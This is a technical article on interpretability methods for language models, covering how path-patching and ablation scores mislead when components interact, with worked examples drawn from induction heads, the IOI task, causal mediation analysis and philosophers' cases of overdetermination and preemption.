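Dropping x₃ alone or x₂ alone doesn't lower the proportion explained, but dropping both leaves an unexplained effect of 1 and lowers the proportion explained to 67%. Adding the separate results therefore underestimates the effect of dropping both. In the max network, adding them overestimates it, because dropping either path lowers the proportion explained to 67% and dropping the other as well lowers it no further.

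Ranking paths by their individual effects has the same problem. The ranking correctly shows which single path a researcher can most safely remove, but using it to choose a set of paths assumes that each path's score would stay about the same whichever other paths the researcher removes.

Reading a score as a share of the total effect is harder still to justify. In the min network, patching x₃ alone doesn't change the output, which suggests a share of zero, but if x₃ is the only path that keeps the reference input, the output is 1, a third of the original 3. In the max network, patching x₃ lowers the output by 1, but keeping only x₃ preserves none of the original output. The contribution of x₃ has no single value in either network unless one first decides what the other paths should carry.

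### How much of induction the simple story explains

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran their largest test on induction, in which a model predicts that a token will be followed by the same token that followed it earlier in the text. For example, GPT-2 confidently predicts "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". The researchers studied a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP layers. Head 0.0 attends to the previous token, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 are induction heads.

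The simplest account of induction makes a claim about each input to the induction heads:

- **Value:** the heads read the token they are about to copy directly from its embedding.
- **Query:** they read the current token directly from its embedding.
- **Key:** they learn which token came before the one to be copied, and they learn it only from head 0.0.

To test each claim, they gave every other path into that input a random text from the same dataset. They measured δ, the absolute difference in the model's loss (its prediction error) on each token. They defined 0% as the result of patching every path through the two induction heads, which changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average.

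| Version of the account | Value | Query | Key | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| With paths through same-position attention | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

Each initial claim explains about half of the behaviour or more when tested separately, but together they explain little more than a quarter. The three claims individually leave 35.9%, 51.3% and 46.7% of the behaviour unexplained. These shares add up to about 134%, but the joint hypothesis leaves only 72% unexplained.

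One natural explanation is that an induction head's inputs interact like the inputs to an AND gate. The head copies the right token only if its query matches the right key and its value carries the right token, so once noising has damaged one input, damaging another should do less harm than it would alone.

These figures don't prove that the paths interact, though, because δ takes absolute values. Suppose that on some token, patching the value paths raises the loss by 0.5 and patching the query paths lowers it by 0.5. The separate unexplained effects add up to 1, but if the two changes simply add, the joint effect is 0. So even when signed effects are perfectly additive, the joint figure can be anything up to the sum of the separate ones. A joint figure above the sum would prove an interaction, but a joint figure of 72% against a sum of 134% could come from interactions, cancellation or both.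 Telling these apart would require the signed change on each token for every combination of patches.

The separate percentages are not shares of a whole. The three separate tests alone make the simple account look much better supported than the joint test does.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then improved the account in three steps. First, they added paths through several first-layer heads that partly attend to their own position, and so pass on information about the same token that the induction heads read directly. This raised the joint result from 28.2% to 48.6%. The separate unexplained shares still summed to 85%, while the joint test left 51% unexplained. Second, they let the queries and keys use the last three tokens instead of one, since a longer match is better evidence of a repeat. This raised the joint result to 55.2%.

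Last, they looked at signed changes on individual tokens. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, the patched model did worse on tokens such as "Bat" and "Newport" when they had appeared earlier in the text. Head 1.5 seemed to do something besides induction, which they called parroting. It treats a token's mere appearance as evidence that the token will appear again. Attention from induction and from parroting goes into the same softmax. The account at that stage left 24% of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, and 54% on less common repeated tokens. Adding the paths that parroting needs brought the joint result over the whole dataset to 73.5%.

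The final figure comes from one joint test, so it doesn't assume that the paths' effects add. But the size of each step depends on the order in which the paths are included. The parroting paths added 18 points at the end, but they might have added more or less if they had been included first.

### Greedy selection and majority votes

Choosing the paths by hand took a lot of inspection and guesswork, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried a simple automatic method on the "organization estimates" prompts. They patched each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn, ranked the heads by how far the output distribution moved, and added them to the hypothesis in order, starting with the largest effect. Treating only heads 9.1 and 8.8 as important recovered 72.8%, and using eight heads recovered 98.0%. They treated the MLP layers as important throughout, so the result applies only to heads.

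The 98.0% was measured on those eight heads together, so it holds whether or not their effects add. But the method added the heads in order of their individual scores. If two heads had been interchangeable, both would have ranked low, and the method would have added them late or never. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the approach "not at all optimal" and offer it as a starting point.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) also found that heads selected by their scores may not work well enough together, this time in a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. The study used path patching to find circuits for several operations. For putting an object somewhere, a cut-off on the scores selected 33 heads in four groups, but these were not faithful enough when tested together. The researchers added heads to each group one at a time until the circuit reached 90% of the model's accuracy,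 which took 41 heads. A second circuit outperformed the whole model, which suggests that some of the heads left out were suppressing the right answer.

A high proportion explained shows that a set of paths is sufficient to carry the behaviour, but not that the set is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a majority vote. Suppose that five identical voters decide the output. If any three keep the reference input, they outvote the other two, so the AUE is zero. Each of the ten possible trios therefore explains 100%, and each ranks higher on the test than the full set of five because it is smaller, even though all five voters take part when the model runs normally.

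### What newer versions change

Many researchers now use "path patching" to mean something narrower than testing a set of paths. The survey by Barez and colleagues defines it as a score for one edge, calculated by taking the output measure on the clean run and subtracting the same measure after replacing what travels along that edge. This score is the edge's noising effect, and automated edge searches use the same kind of score. The definition leaves open whether the scores of several edges add.

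Some studies patch the receiving head's inputs separately. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) patches the value input to see whether the receiving head reads what an earlier head wrote, and the query input to see whether the earlier head affects where the receiving head attends. The paper searches for a circuit in five greedy stages, prunes it, and compares the result with ten random sets of heads of the same size. In one model, pruning removed a whole group of heads that the search had found. The paper suggests that other heads may carry the same information, or that the information may already be present where the model needs it.

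*Accelerated path patching* speeds up the search. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) first discard the heads that score as unimportant on both a standard pruning measure and one based on how much a head's activations differ between clean and corrupted prompts. This shrinks the search space by 56% on average and cuts the running time by 60% to 93%. They then apply ordinary path patching to the remaining heads and keep a sender if its score is a set number of standard deviations from the average. They point out that path patching isolates the causal pathways between heads, while pruning ignores how heads interact. But path patching still scores each sender separately, so two interchangeable senders can both fall below the threshold. On a task about completing code documentation, a circuit they found by pruning alone outperformed the path-patching circuit despite missing some of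 its heads, and they conclude that there may be no unique correct circuit.

In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) don't freeze the components between sender and receiver. They corrupt the sender, let all those components respond, and then patch only the receiver's altered output into a second clean run. Their "total-effect" score therefore includes routes through intermediate heads and MLP layers. They caution that a high score doesn't establish direct communication between two heads, and that the method favours pairs whose receiver strongly influences the output.

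Without freezing, the scores can overlap even when everything is linear. Take three components with A = 1, B = A and C = A + B, where C is the output, and let the corrupted value of A be 0. Corrupting A lowers the output by 2. The total-effect score for A and C is 2, because it includes the route through B, and the score for A and B is 1, so the scores sum to 3. With B frozen, the scores are 1 and 1, which sum to the actual change of 2. Nguyen and colleagues use their scores only to rank pairs and draw the ten strongest, and they test the selected heads together. When the task was to choose a premise or a rule in a logic problem, patching about 3% of the heads as a group restored nearly all of the clean logit difference.

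*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) goes back to complete paths. It removes or replaces a single path from the input to the logits by passing the change from node to node along it, while every other path keeps its clean value. In the two-layer network, this gives exactly the single-path effects in the table. A language model has too many paths to score them all, so *IPE* searches backwards from the logits and extends a partial path only while its effect stays above a threshold.

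This search assumes that a complete path matters no more than the partial path it extends. A partial path stands for all the routes that share its ending, so if two routes have large effects that cancel, the search discards both. The search fails in the opposite way on the min network. The partial path from f₁ to the output has an effect of 1, so the search extends it, but both extensions score 0 and it finds no complete path through f₁.

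To compare their results with other methods, Brunello and colleagues score each edge by adding up the scores of all the paths that use it. For the edge from f₁ to the output, this gives 0 in the min network and 2 in the max network. Patching the edge itself gives 1 in both. On the IOI task, the method recovered 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but only 47.6% of the edges. On a public benchmark, it was among the best methods for GPT-2 small, with a distance of 0.02 between circuit and model, compared with 0.75 for a random circuit. On the larger Qwen-2.5, its distance was 0.57, not far from the random circuit's 0.72. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search covered too few edges in the deeper model. Their results don't show how much of the shortfall, if any, comes from adding the scores.

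Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) also make paths add by construction. They hold the attention weights fixed, which turns each head into a matrix, and replace each MLP layer with its tangent, the best linear approximation near a chosen input. Multiplying the pieces along a path gives a single vector, whose dot product with the input is the path's contribution. Normalisation hardly changed the direction of these vectors in the cases they checked, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. But it does affect their length, and so the size of the contributions being added.

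For the two-layer network at the reference input, this approach gives contributions of 1, 1, 0 and 0 in the min version and 1, 1, 1 and 1 in the max version, the same as patching one path at a time. The contributions sum to the correct output of 3 only after adding a constant from the tangent to f₁, which is +1 in the min version and −1 in the max version. This constant belongs to no path and equals the difference between the total and the sum of the single-path effects.

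## What does one patching score contain when a component interacts with the rest of the model?

Interactions affect a component's patching score even when that score isn't added to any others. The component writes to a residual stream that already carries information from everywhere else, and later layers respond to the combination. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the noising effect of a single component is therefore the sum of its denoising effect and an interaction between the component and its bypass. The bypass is all the routes by which information reaches later layers without passing through that component.

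### Four runs of the model

For an attention head, the bypass is the residual stream entering the layer plus the outputs of the other heads in that layer. For an MLP layer, it is the stream that the MLP reads, which also continues past it. Some models, such as Pythia, run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, so a head's bypass also includes the output of that layer's MLP. Later layers read the sum of the component's output and the bypass, so the two together determine the model's output.

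Let m and b be the clean values of the component and its bypass, and m′ and b′ the corrupted ones. As a toy example, suppose the rest of the model multiplies the two, so that Y = m·b, with clean values m = 2 and b = 3 and corrupted values of 1 for both. There are four possible runs:

| Run | Component | Bypass | Output | Toy example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | Y(m, b) | 2 × 3 = 6 |
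| Noising | corrupted | clean | Y(m′, b) | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Denoising | clean | corrupted | Y(m, b′) | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | Y(m′, b′) | 1 × 1 = 1 |

The two patching scores are

noising effect = Y(m, b) − Y(m′, b) = 6 − 3 = 3

denoising effect = Y(m, b′) − Y(m′, b′) = 2 − 1 = 1

Both measure the same change in the component, between 1 and 2. Under noising the bypass multiplies that change by 3, and under denoising it multiplies it by 1. The interaction is the difference between the two scores:

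interaction = Y(m, b) − Y(m′, b) − Y(m, b′) + Y(m′, b′) = 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2

Rearranging gives the main identity:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The total effect of switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt is 6 − 1 = 5. To account for all of it, we also need what the bypass does while the component stays corrupted, which is the pure direct effect:

pure direct effect = Y(m′, b) − Y(m′, b′) = 3 − 1 = 2

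total effect = denoising effect + pure direct effect + interaction = 1 + 2 + 2 = 5

When the three terms on the right are written out, everything cancels except Y(m, b) − Y(m′, b′). "Direct" here only means "not through this component", so in a transformer the direct route may run through hundreds of other heads.

The interaction depends on the bypass as much as on the component. Corrupting only the bypass lowers the output by 6 − 2 = 4, which is the bypass's pure direct effect of 2 plus the same interaction of 2. The total effect of corrupting both is 5. Adding the noising effects of the component and the bypass gives 3 + 4 = 7, because the interaction is counted twice. Adding their denoising effects gives 1 + 2 = 3, because the interaction is left out.

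The identity is algebraic and holds for any function of two inputs, but it leaves open the interaction's size and sign. With A as the component and B as its bypass, the interaction is −1 for the OR receiver, +1 for AND and 0 for ADDER, as under denoising. A positive interaction means that the component has a larger effect when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt, and a negative one means that it has a smaller effect, for instance because something else is already producing the same effect.

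If the interaction is large enough, the two scores can have opposite signs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compare this to an epidemiological study of the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, in which alcohol appeared to cause infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones.

### Why the same effect has several names

Researchers borrowed these quantities from causal mediation analysis, which divides a treatment's effect into the part that goes through an intermediate variable and the rest. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) discusses a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. One can find the drug's direct effect by holding aspirin intake fixed, but this method doesn't work for the indirect effect, because holding a variable fixed cannot switch off the drug's direct route while leaving the aspirin route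 on.

Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if treated. Any improvement must then come from the aspirin. If treatment corresponds to the clean prompt and aspirin to the component, this is a corrupted run with the component set to its clean value. Pearl's natural indirect effect is then the same as the denoising effect.

The noising effect also appears, less obviously, in Pearl's paper. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from treated to untreated. That reverse effect is the noising effect with its sign flipped, so in the toy example the theorem gives 5 = 2 − (−3). Pearl calls the general relationship strange-looking, but it splits the total effect in the same way as above. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its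 effect, so the direct and indirect effects of a single change add up to the total.

Epidemiologists gave both versions names of their own, "pure" and "total", which go back to James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992. As De Stavola (2014), in *Multiple Mediators*, sets out, there are two ways to split a total effect in two:

total effect = pure direct + total indirect = 2 + 3

total effect = total direct + pure indirect = 4 + 1

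The splits differ only in which term includes the interaction. In 2013, the biostatistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed keeping the interaction as a third term, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues use that version for transformers.

| | Pearl | Epidemiology | Vaidvanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising effect | natural indirect effect | pure indirect effect | PIE |
| Noising effect | natural indirect effect of the reverse change, sign flipped | total indirect effect | NIE |

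Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use "natural indirect effect" for noising because noising is the more common practice, and attribute the usage to VanderWeele. The follow-up *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two abbreviations but says that the noising effect is what VanderWeele calls the total indirect effect, which fits De Stavola's account better. Readers who see "NIE" in an interpretability paper have to check which prompt the patched run started from.

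The word "pure" can also mislead. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the denoising effect as the effect that flows exclusively through the component. This is right in the sense that no other route carries anything from the clean prompt. But later layers still combine the component's output with a corrupted bypass, and a different bypass would give a different number. If we swap the labels and call the corrupted prompt clean, the toy example has a noising effect of −1 and a denoising effect of −3. The two scores have traded places and changed sign, but the interaction is still 2. Which score counts as "pure" therefore depends on which prompt we take as the baseline.

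### The recanting witness

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) had already given a reason to expect trouble with effects along a single route. The paper examines when experiments can measure a treatment's effect along chosen paths only. In its example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, and both pneumonia and antibiotics affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if it had no influence on the use of antibiotics. Pneumonia would have to be at its with-AZT level where it harms the patient directly and, at the same time, at its without-AZT level where it leads to a prescription.

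Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a recanting witness, because it gives one story along one path and a different story along another. Three conditions define it:

- A chosen path leads from the treatment to the witness.
- A chosen path leads from the witness to the outcome.
- An excluded path also leads from the witness to the outcome.

AZT also causes headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. In the example, headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so one can exclude that route without creating a witness, and experiments can measure the remaining effect.

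With a witness they cannot, even if every variable is open to experiment. Avin and colleagues prove this by constructing two models that no experiment can tell apart. In both, a treatment affects a yes-or-no variable R, and there are three equally common types of people:

| Type | Model 1: R untreated → treated | Model 2: R untreated → treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 2 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
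| 3 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In both models, R is 1 for two thirds of untreated people and one third of treated people, so every trial gives the same result under either model. But the treatment changes R for everyone in the first model and for only a third of people in the second. If R is a recanting witness, the effect along the chosen paths depends on how R's treated and untreated values are paired within each person, because one path uses the treated value and the other uses the untreated value.

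In a transformer, the stream entering a layer always has this role, because it feeds the component and the skip connection also carries it around the component to later layers. Isolating the route through the component requires the stream to have its clean value where the component reads it and its corrupted value where it continues past. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that every component in a transformer has a recanting witness, because the skip connections are part of the architecture.

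The theorem applies to patients, whom nobody can both treat and not treat at the same time. It does not carry over to models, because a researcher can run a model on both prompts, save all the activations, and combine them at will, which leaves nothing to infer. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that denoising computes the effect along the component's route exactly. The graph still has the same shape, with two routes that leave the same point and meet again later, so they can interact. But they don't always interact, and Avin and colleagues note that a witness causes no problem in linear models.

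### Interaction as curvature

How much the two routes interact depends on the computation after they meet. Let z be the residual stream that the component writes to, and let Ψ(z) be the output measure. Let δ_m = m − m′ be the change in the component and δ_b = b − b′ the change in the bypass. The four runs add δ_m, δ_b, both or neither to the corrupted stream, so their values of z form the corners of a parallelogram.

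Denoising takes the step δ_m starting from the corrupted corner. The noising effect is the change over the same step, taken from the corner where δ_b has already been added. The two can differ only if the slope of Ψ along δ_m changes as the stream moves along δ_b. The rate at which a slope changes is a second derivative, and adding it up over the whole parallelogram gives

interaction = δ_mᵀ H̄ δ_b

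where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_m‖ × ‖δ_b‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

In the toy example, the component and its bypass are two coordinates of the stream, and Ψ multiplies them, so Ψ's mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere. The component changes by 1 and the bypass by 2, so the interaction is 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, as before.

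The interaction is zero if the component or the bypass doesn't change between the prompts. It is also zero if Ψ is additively separable on the parallelogram, meaning it is one function of the step along δ_m plus another function of the step along δ_b. Linear functions are separable, and so are some curved ones. For example, with Y = m² + b² and the same values, corrupting the component lowers the output by 3 whatever the bypass is. Only curvature that involves both changes at once contributes to the interaction. Because the formula averages this curvature, positive values in one part of the parallelogram can cancel negative values in another, so an interaction of zero doesn't prove that the component and the bypass never influence each other.

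Ψ covers only what comes after the component, so if everything downstream were linear, an MLP layer's noising and denoising effects would be equal, however nonlinear the layer itself is. The curvature formula requires Ψ to be smooth. Softmax, the activation functions in GPT-2 and most recent models, and normalisation with its small added constant are all smooth. The OR and AND receivers use ReLUs, which have a kink, so the formula doesn't apply to them, though the definition from four runs still does.

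Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested the effect of distance on six heads in GPT-2 small by moving each head's patched output gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as expected from the formula if the average curvature stays about the same along the way.

### How far the two rankings disagree

If interactions were small everywhere, it would hardly matter which score a researcher used. To find out, Vaidvanathan and colleagues computed both scores for every attention head, averaged each over the prompts, and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

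| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | the two names swap | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | the gender information changes | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | the starting year changes to one ending in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | unrelated names (the ABC distribution) | 0.509 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the ending should be above 32. Larger models showed less agreement on the last two tasks in the table, with the correlation falling to 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL. When the correlation is this low, a head's place in one ranking barely predicts its place in the other, so a list of "the most important heads" depends mostly on which direction the researcher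 patched in.

The two IOI rows are the most informative because they share a model and task and differ only in the corruption. The curvature bound offers an explanation, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues adopt: when the two prompts are nearly alike, the component and its bypass both change little, and the product of two small changes is even smaller.

Symmetry could also explain part of the pattern, which makes the high correlations weaker evidence that interactions are small. When the corruption swaps the names, the corrupted prompt is a normal IOI prompt whose right answer is the other name. Reversing the pair swaps the clean and corrupted prompts and flips the sign of the logit difference, because the right answer has changed. The noising effect for the reversed pair therefore equals the denoising effect for the original. If a dataset contains both orders about equally often, the two average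 scores must nearly agree, however large the interactions on individual pairs are. The same argument applies to swaps between singular and plural, but not to unrelated names, because an ABC prompt has no right answer.

A rank correlation doesn't measure how much the noising and denoising effects differ in size. If every head's contribution were multiplied by the same bypass, as in the toy example, all the noising effects would be three times the denoising effects, yet the correlation would be 1. A low correlation can also mislead, because most heads do very little on any one task and tiny differences can change their ranking. It is better to report the interaction, in units of logit difference.

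The bound also helps explain why Jesse Vig and colleagues assumed no interaction when they brought mediation analysis to language models in 2020. They had some support for the assumption, because the two effects were nearly equal across attention heads on Winobias, a dataset for studying gender bias. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that Vig's corruption changed a single pronoun, from "she" to "he", which keeps both changes small. This explanation is plausible, but on the gender-bias task they took from Vig's work, the correlation was only 0.603. A small edit to the prompt makes a large interaction less likely, but the interaction still has to be measured to rule that out.

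### Models in which almost everything adds

Researchers who develop methods for finding circuits need models whose circuits they already know. Tracr, for example, compiles a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can compare the circuit a method finds with the one the program specifies.

Compiled transformers are also unusually additive. Tracr assigns each program variable its own set of directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to the others, and each operation reads only the variables specified by the program. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction occurs only if one of those operations also uses another input that differs between the prompts, as when it compares two counts that have both changed. Otherwise, the effects of the component and its bypass add.

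Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested all 129 Tracr programs in the repository of InterpBench, a benchmark for circuit discovery. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output.

For those 99 programs, the noising and denoising effects of any component are equal. A benchmark built on these programs cannot show whether one patching direction is better than the other, or whether a method handles interactions, since a method that ignores interactions can score just as well. Good results on compiled models are still useful as a minimum requirement, because a method that fails where effects add is unlikely to do better where they don't. But they give no reason to expect the same accuracy on GPT-2 medium, where the two directions hardly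 agree on IOI. Reporting benchmark results for the 30 programs with interactions separately from the other 99 would help.

### Does the interaction belong in the score?

*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) argues against treating this kind of interaction as a nuisance, as statisticians often do, and gives simplified examples in which it is the most interesting part. Interaction can likewise seem like a nuisance in a patching score meant to describe the component itself, and denoising can seem like the way to remove it.

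Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, which can lead to cancer. This damage is reversible, so if the reflux stops, the inflammation heals and no cancer follows. High radiation exposure can damage the gonads and cause infertility, but this damage is permanent and remains after the exposure ends. In patching terms, the inflammation has a noising effect but no denoising effect, since healing it in a patient with reflux prevents cancer, while inflicting it on a patient without reflux does not cause cancer. The gonadal damage has both effects. The interaction distinguishes reversible from irreversible damage, which a doctor would want to know.

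In their clownfish example, all clownfish are born male, and one adult in a group becomes female. The group of males is the treatment, the female is the mediator, and offspring are the outcome. Males alone produce no offspring, so the direct effect is zero. A female alone also produces none, so the denoising effect is zero too, and the whole effect comes from the interaction. Judged by the denoising score, the female would seem irrelevant to reproduction.

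Vaidvanathan and colleagues found the same thing in the IOI circuit, where some heads that the name movers depend on have denoising effects close to zero. Switching to denoising would miss these heads, just as noising misses heads that have a substitute. Using more similar prompts, such as two that both contain a repeated name, shrinks the interactions but also makes patching less likely to find the heads that detect repetition.

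One could split the interaction evenly by averaging the two scores. In the toy example, this gives the component (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 and the bypass (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, which add up to the total of 5. But the component's score of 2 no longer predicts what the model loses when we corrupt the component or what it regains when we restore it.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction as a diagnostic. If it is small, the component has about the same effect whichever of the two prompts the rest of the model is processing, so the choice of patching direction matters little for that component. A large interaction means that the score depends on the prompts and that a ranking based on it may miss something. Anyone who has already measured the noising effects can measure the interaction with only one more patched run per component and prompt pair, which gives the denoising effects.

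This seems the right approach, although the diagnostic is coarse. It treats everything outside the component as one block, so finding which other components it interacts with requires patching several together. Different relationships can also produce an interaction of the same sign. Averaging over prompts can hide an interaction, as with the swapped names, where interactions of opposite sign cancel. The check is most useful for components with a noising effect near zero. Many of them do nothing on the task, but an input to an OR gate gets the same score because its denoising effect of 1 and its interaction of −1 cancel.

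## Which causes do one-at-a-time interventions miss?

A component with a noising effect of zero may be irrelevant, or another component may compensate when it is noised. Philosophers of causation have long argued over cases like this, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies their examples to interpretability. In David Lewis's 1973 counterfactual theory, an event E depends on an event C if E would have happened with C and would not have happened without it. Noising tests for this kind of dependence by treating the clean run as the case where C happens and the noised run as the case where it doesn't.

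Mueller argues that one-at-a-time interventions miss a cause when another cause would produce the same effect in its absence. Mueller also argues that the effects they measure are not necessarily transitive: A can affect B, and B can affect the output, without A affecting the output.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. The rocks arrive together and the bottle breaks. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken it, so the breaking depends on neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that several causes operate at once and each would have been enough.

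Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the empty space where the bottle stood. Billy's throw would have broken the bottle, but Suzy's got in the way. This is preemption. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) writes it as a set of equations:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws AND NOT Suzy hits

bottle breaks = Suzy hits OR Billy hits

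Deleting "AND NOT Suzy hits" gives the version where the rocks arrive together. In the table, 1 means the intervention saves the bottle and 0 means the bottle still breaks.

| Intervention | Rocks arrive together | Suzy's rock arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Suzy's throw | 0 | 0 |
| Stop Billy's throw | 0 | 0 |
| Stop both throws | 1 | 1 |
| Stop Suzy's throw, hold "Billy hits" at its actual value | 0 | 1 |
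| Stop Billy's throw, hold "Suzy hits" at its actual value | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows are the same in both columns because the bottle is an OR receiver of the two throws in both cases. The cases differ only when Billy's hit is held fixed. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition of causation allows this, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains that the variables held fixed are called witnesses. Path patching does much the same thing when it freezes the backup name movers at their clean values. Freezing doesn't reveal either throw's effect when the rocks arrive together, because the other rock's hit is then frozen at 1.

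In a network, overdetermination could mean that two neurons each drive a third close to its maximum activation. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geography terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a neuron that predicts country names. If both are active on every prompt in a narrow set, removing either one changes little. Prompts that activate only one would reveal its effect, which is a reason to use varied data. The standard example of preemption is the backup name movers.

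Mueller says that ablation would find the preempting component but miss the preempted one, the backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect. With a perfect backup, as in the table, removing the main component also changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real backups tend to be imperfect, and cite a measurement in which they made up for about 70% of the loss, so removing the main component usually still has a visible effect.

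The backup itself can be completely invisible. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a dormant backup can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing. A small example shows how. Let

Y = P + max(0, b − 2P)

where P is the main component, b is the backup and both are 1. A third component n is also 1, but nothing reads it. The output is 1, and removing b or n leaves it at 1. Slightly changing either has no effect. Once P is gone, though, removing b lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing n still does nothing. No score computed from these three measurements on the intact model can tell b from n.

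Whether a preempted component counts as a missed cause depends on the question. A dormant backup doesn't produce the intact model's answer, just as Billy didn't break the bottle, so an explanation of that one answer can leave it out. But someone who wants to delete the behaviour from the model can't ignore the backup, because it will take over. Overdetermination is worse because it hides components that are contributing to the intact model's answer. It is also harder to search for, since researchers may have no component to start from. With preemption, as Mueller notes, they can ablate the components they have already found and see what becomes important.

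### The hiker and the boulder

Another philosophers' example illustrates the second problem. A boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Whether the hiker ducks depends on the boulder, and whether the hiker survives depends on ducking. Yet the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved, so survival doesn't depend on the boulder. The boulder endangers the hiker but also prompts the hiker to duck, and the two effects cancel.

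The equivalent in a model is an early component A that changes a later component B, which changes the output, even though patching A leaves the output unchanged. This can happen because another route cancels A's effect through B, or because A has too little influence on B. For example, suppose that B = A + 10 and that the output is 1 whenever B is above 5. Setting B to 0 would change the output, but corrupting A from 1 to 0 only lowers B from 11 to 10.

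Dependence does chain under some conditions, which Mueller takes from Halpern. Let each of A, B and C have two possible values. C depends on A if:

- A = a₁ leads to B = b₁, which leads to C = c₁.
- A = a₂ leads to B = b₂, and the two together lead to C = c₂.
- c₁ and c₂ are different.

The hiker example fails the last condition because the hiker also survives when there is no boulder and no ducking. Checking these conditions requires knowing what C does when A changes, which is what we wanted to infer, so a second set that doesn't require this is more useful. If C depends on B, then C also depends on A as long as A can bring B to every value B can take and every path from A to C runs through B. The hiker example fails the path condition because the boulder also threatens the hiker directly. The numerical example fails the other condition because A can't bring B to 0.

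Mueller expects both sets to fail in most networks. Many neurons influence B at once, so A alone rarely determines its value, and the number of paths around B grows exponentially with the distance between layers. In a transformer, the skip connections guarantee a path around any single head or MLP layer. The whole residual stream at a given layer is an exception, since everything must pass through it. Mueller suggests that chains through the full stream would be transitive, but this seems too strong, because a single neuron can't set the whole stream to an arbitrary value, and the change it makes may lie in a direction that no later component reads.

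An edge in a circuit is therefore best read as a claim about only the two components it connects. As a result, researchers lose the components that explain how intermediate features arise if they keep only those that affect the output, but the circuit becomes too large to read if they keep everything that affects any part of it.

### Where a succession feature comes from

Mueller illustrates the choice with Pythia 70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. Samuel Marks and colleagues had traced how it continues numbered lists, for example by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. The components they studied were features from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split activations into many parts, most of them zero. They found two mechanisms. One copies earlier elements of the list, and the other, a general succession mechanism, promotes the next item in a sequence. The succession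 mechanism began at an attention feature in layer 3 that had no incoming edges, so the graph showed no cause for it.

Mueller reran the same search on the same prompts and changed only the target metric, from the model's next-token prediction to the activation of the layer-3 feature. The new circuit contained upstream features that the original lacked:

- **Numbers:** layer-0 features for particular numbers feed layer-1 features for sequences of numbers in any order, which feed layer-2 features for increasing sequences.
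- **Commas:** layer-0 features for all commas feed layer-1 features for commas inside lists of numbers, which feed layer-2 features for commas and items in such lists.

This makes the succession feature much easier to understand and suggests that it deals mainly with numbers rather than sequences in general. But the search also found features for numbers inside a citation format common in this dataset, which probably reflect the prompts more than succession. Mueller therefore recommends more varied datasets and tests on held-out data that differs in controlled ways.

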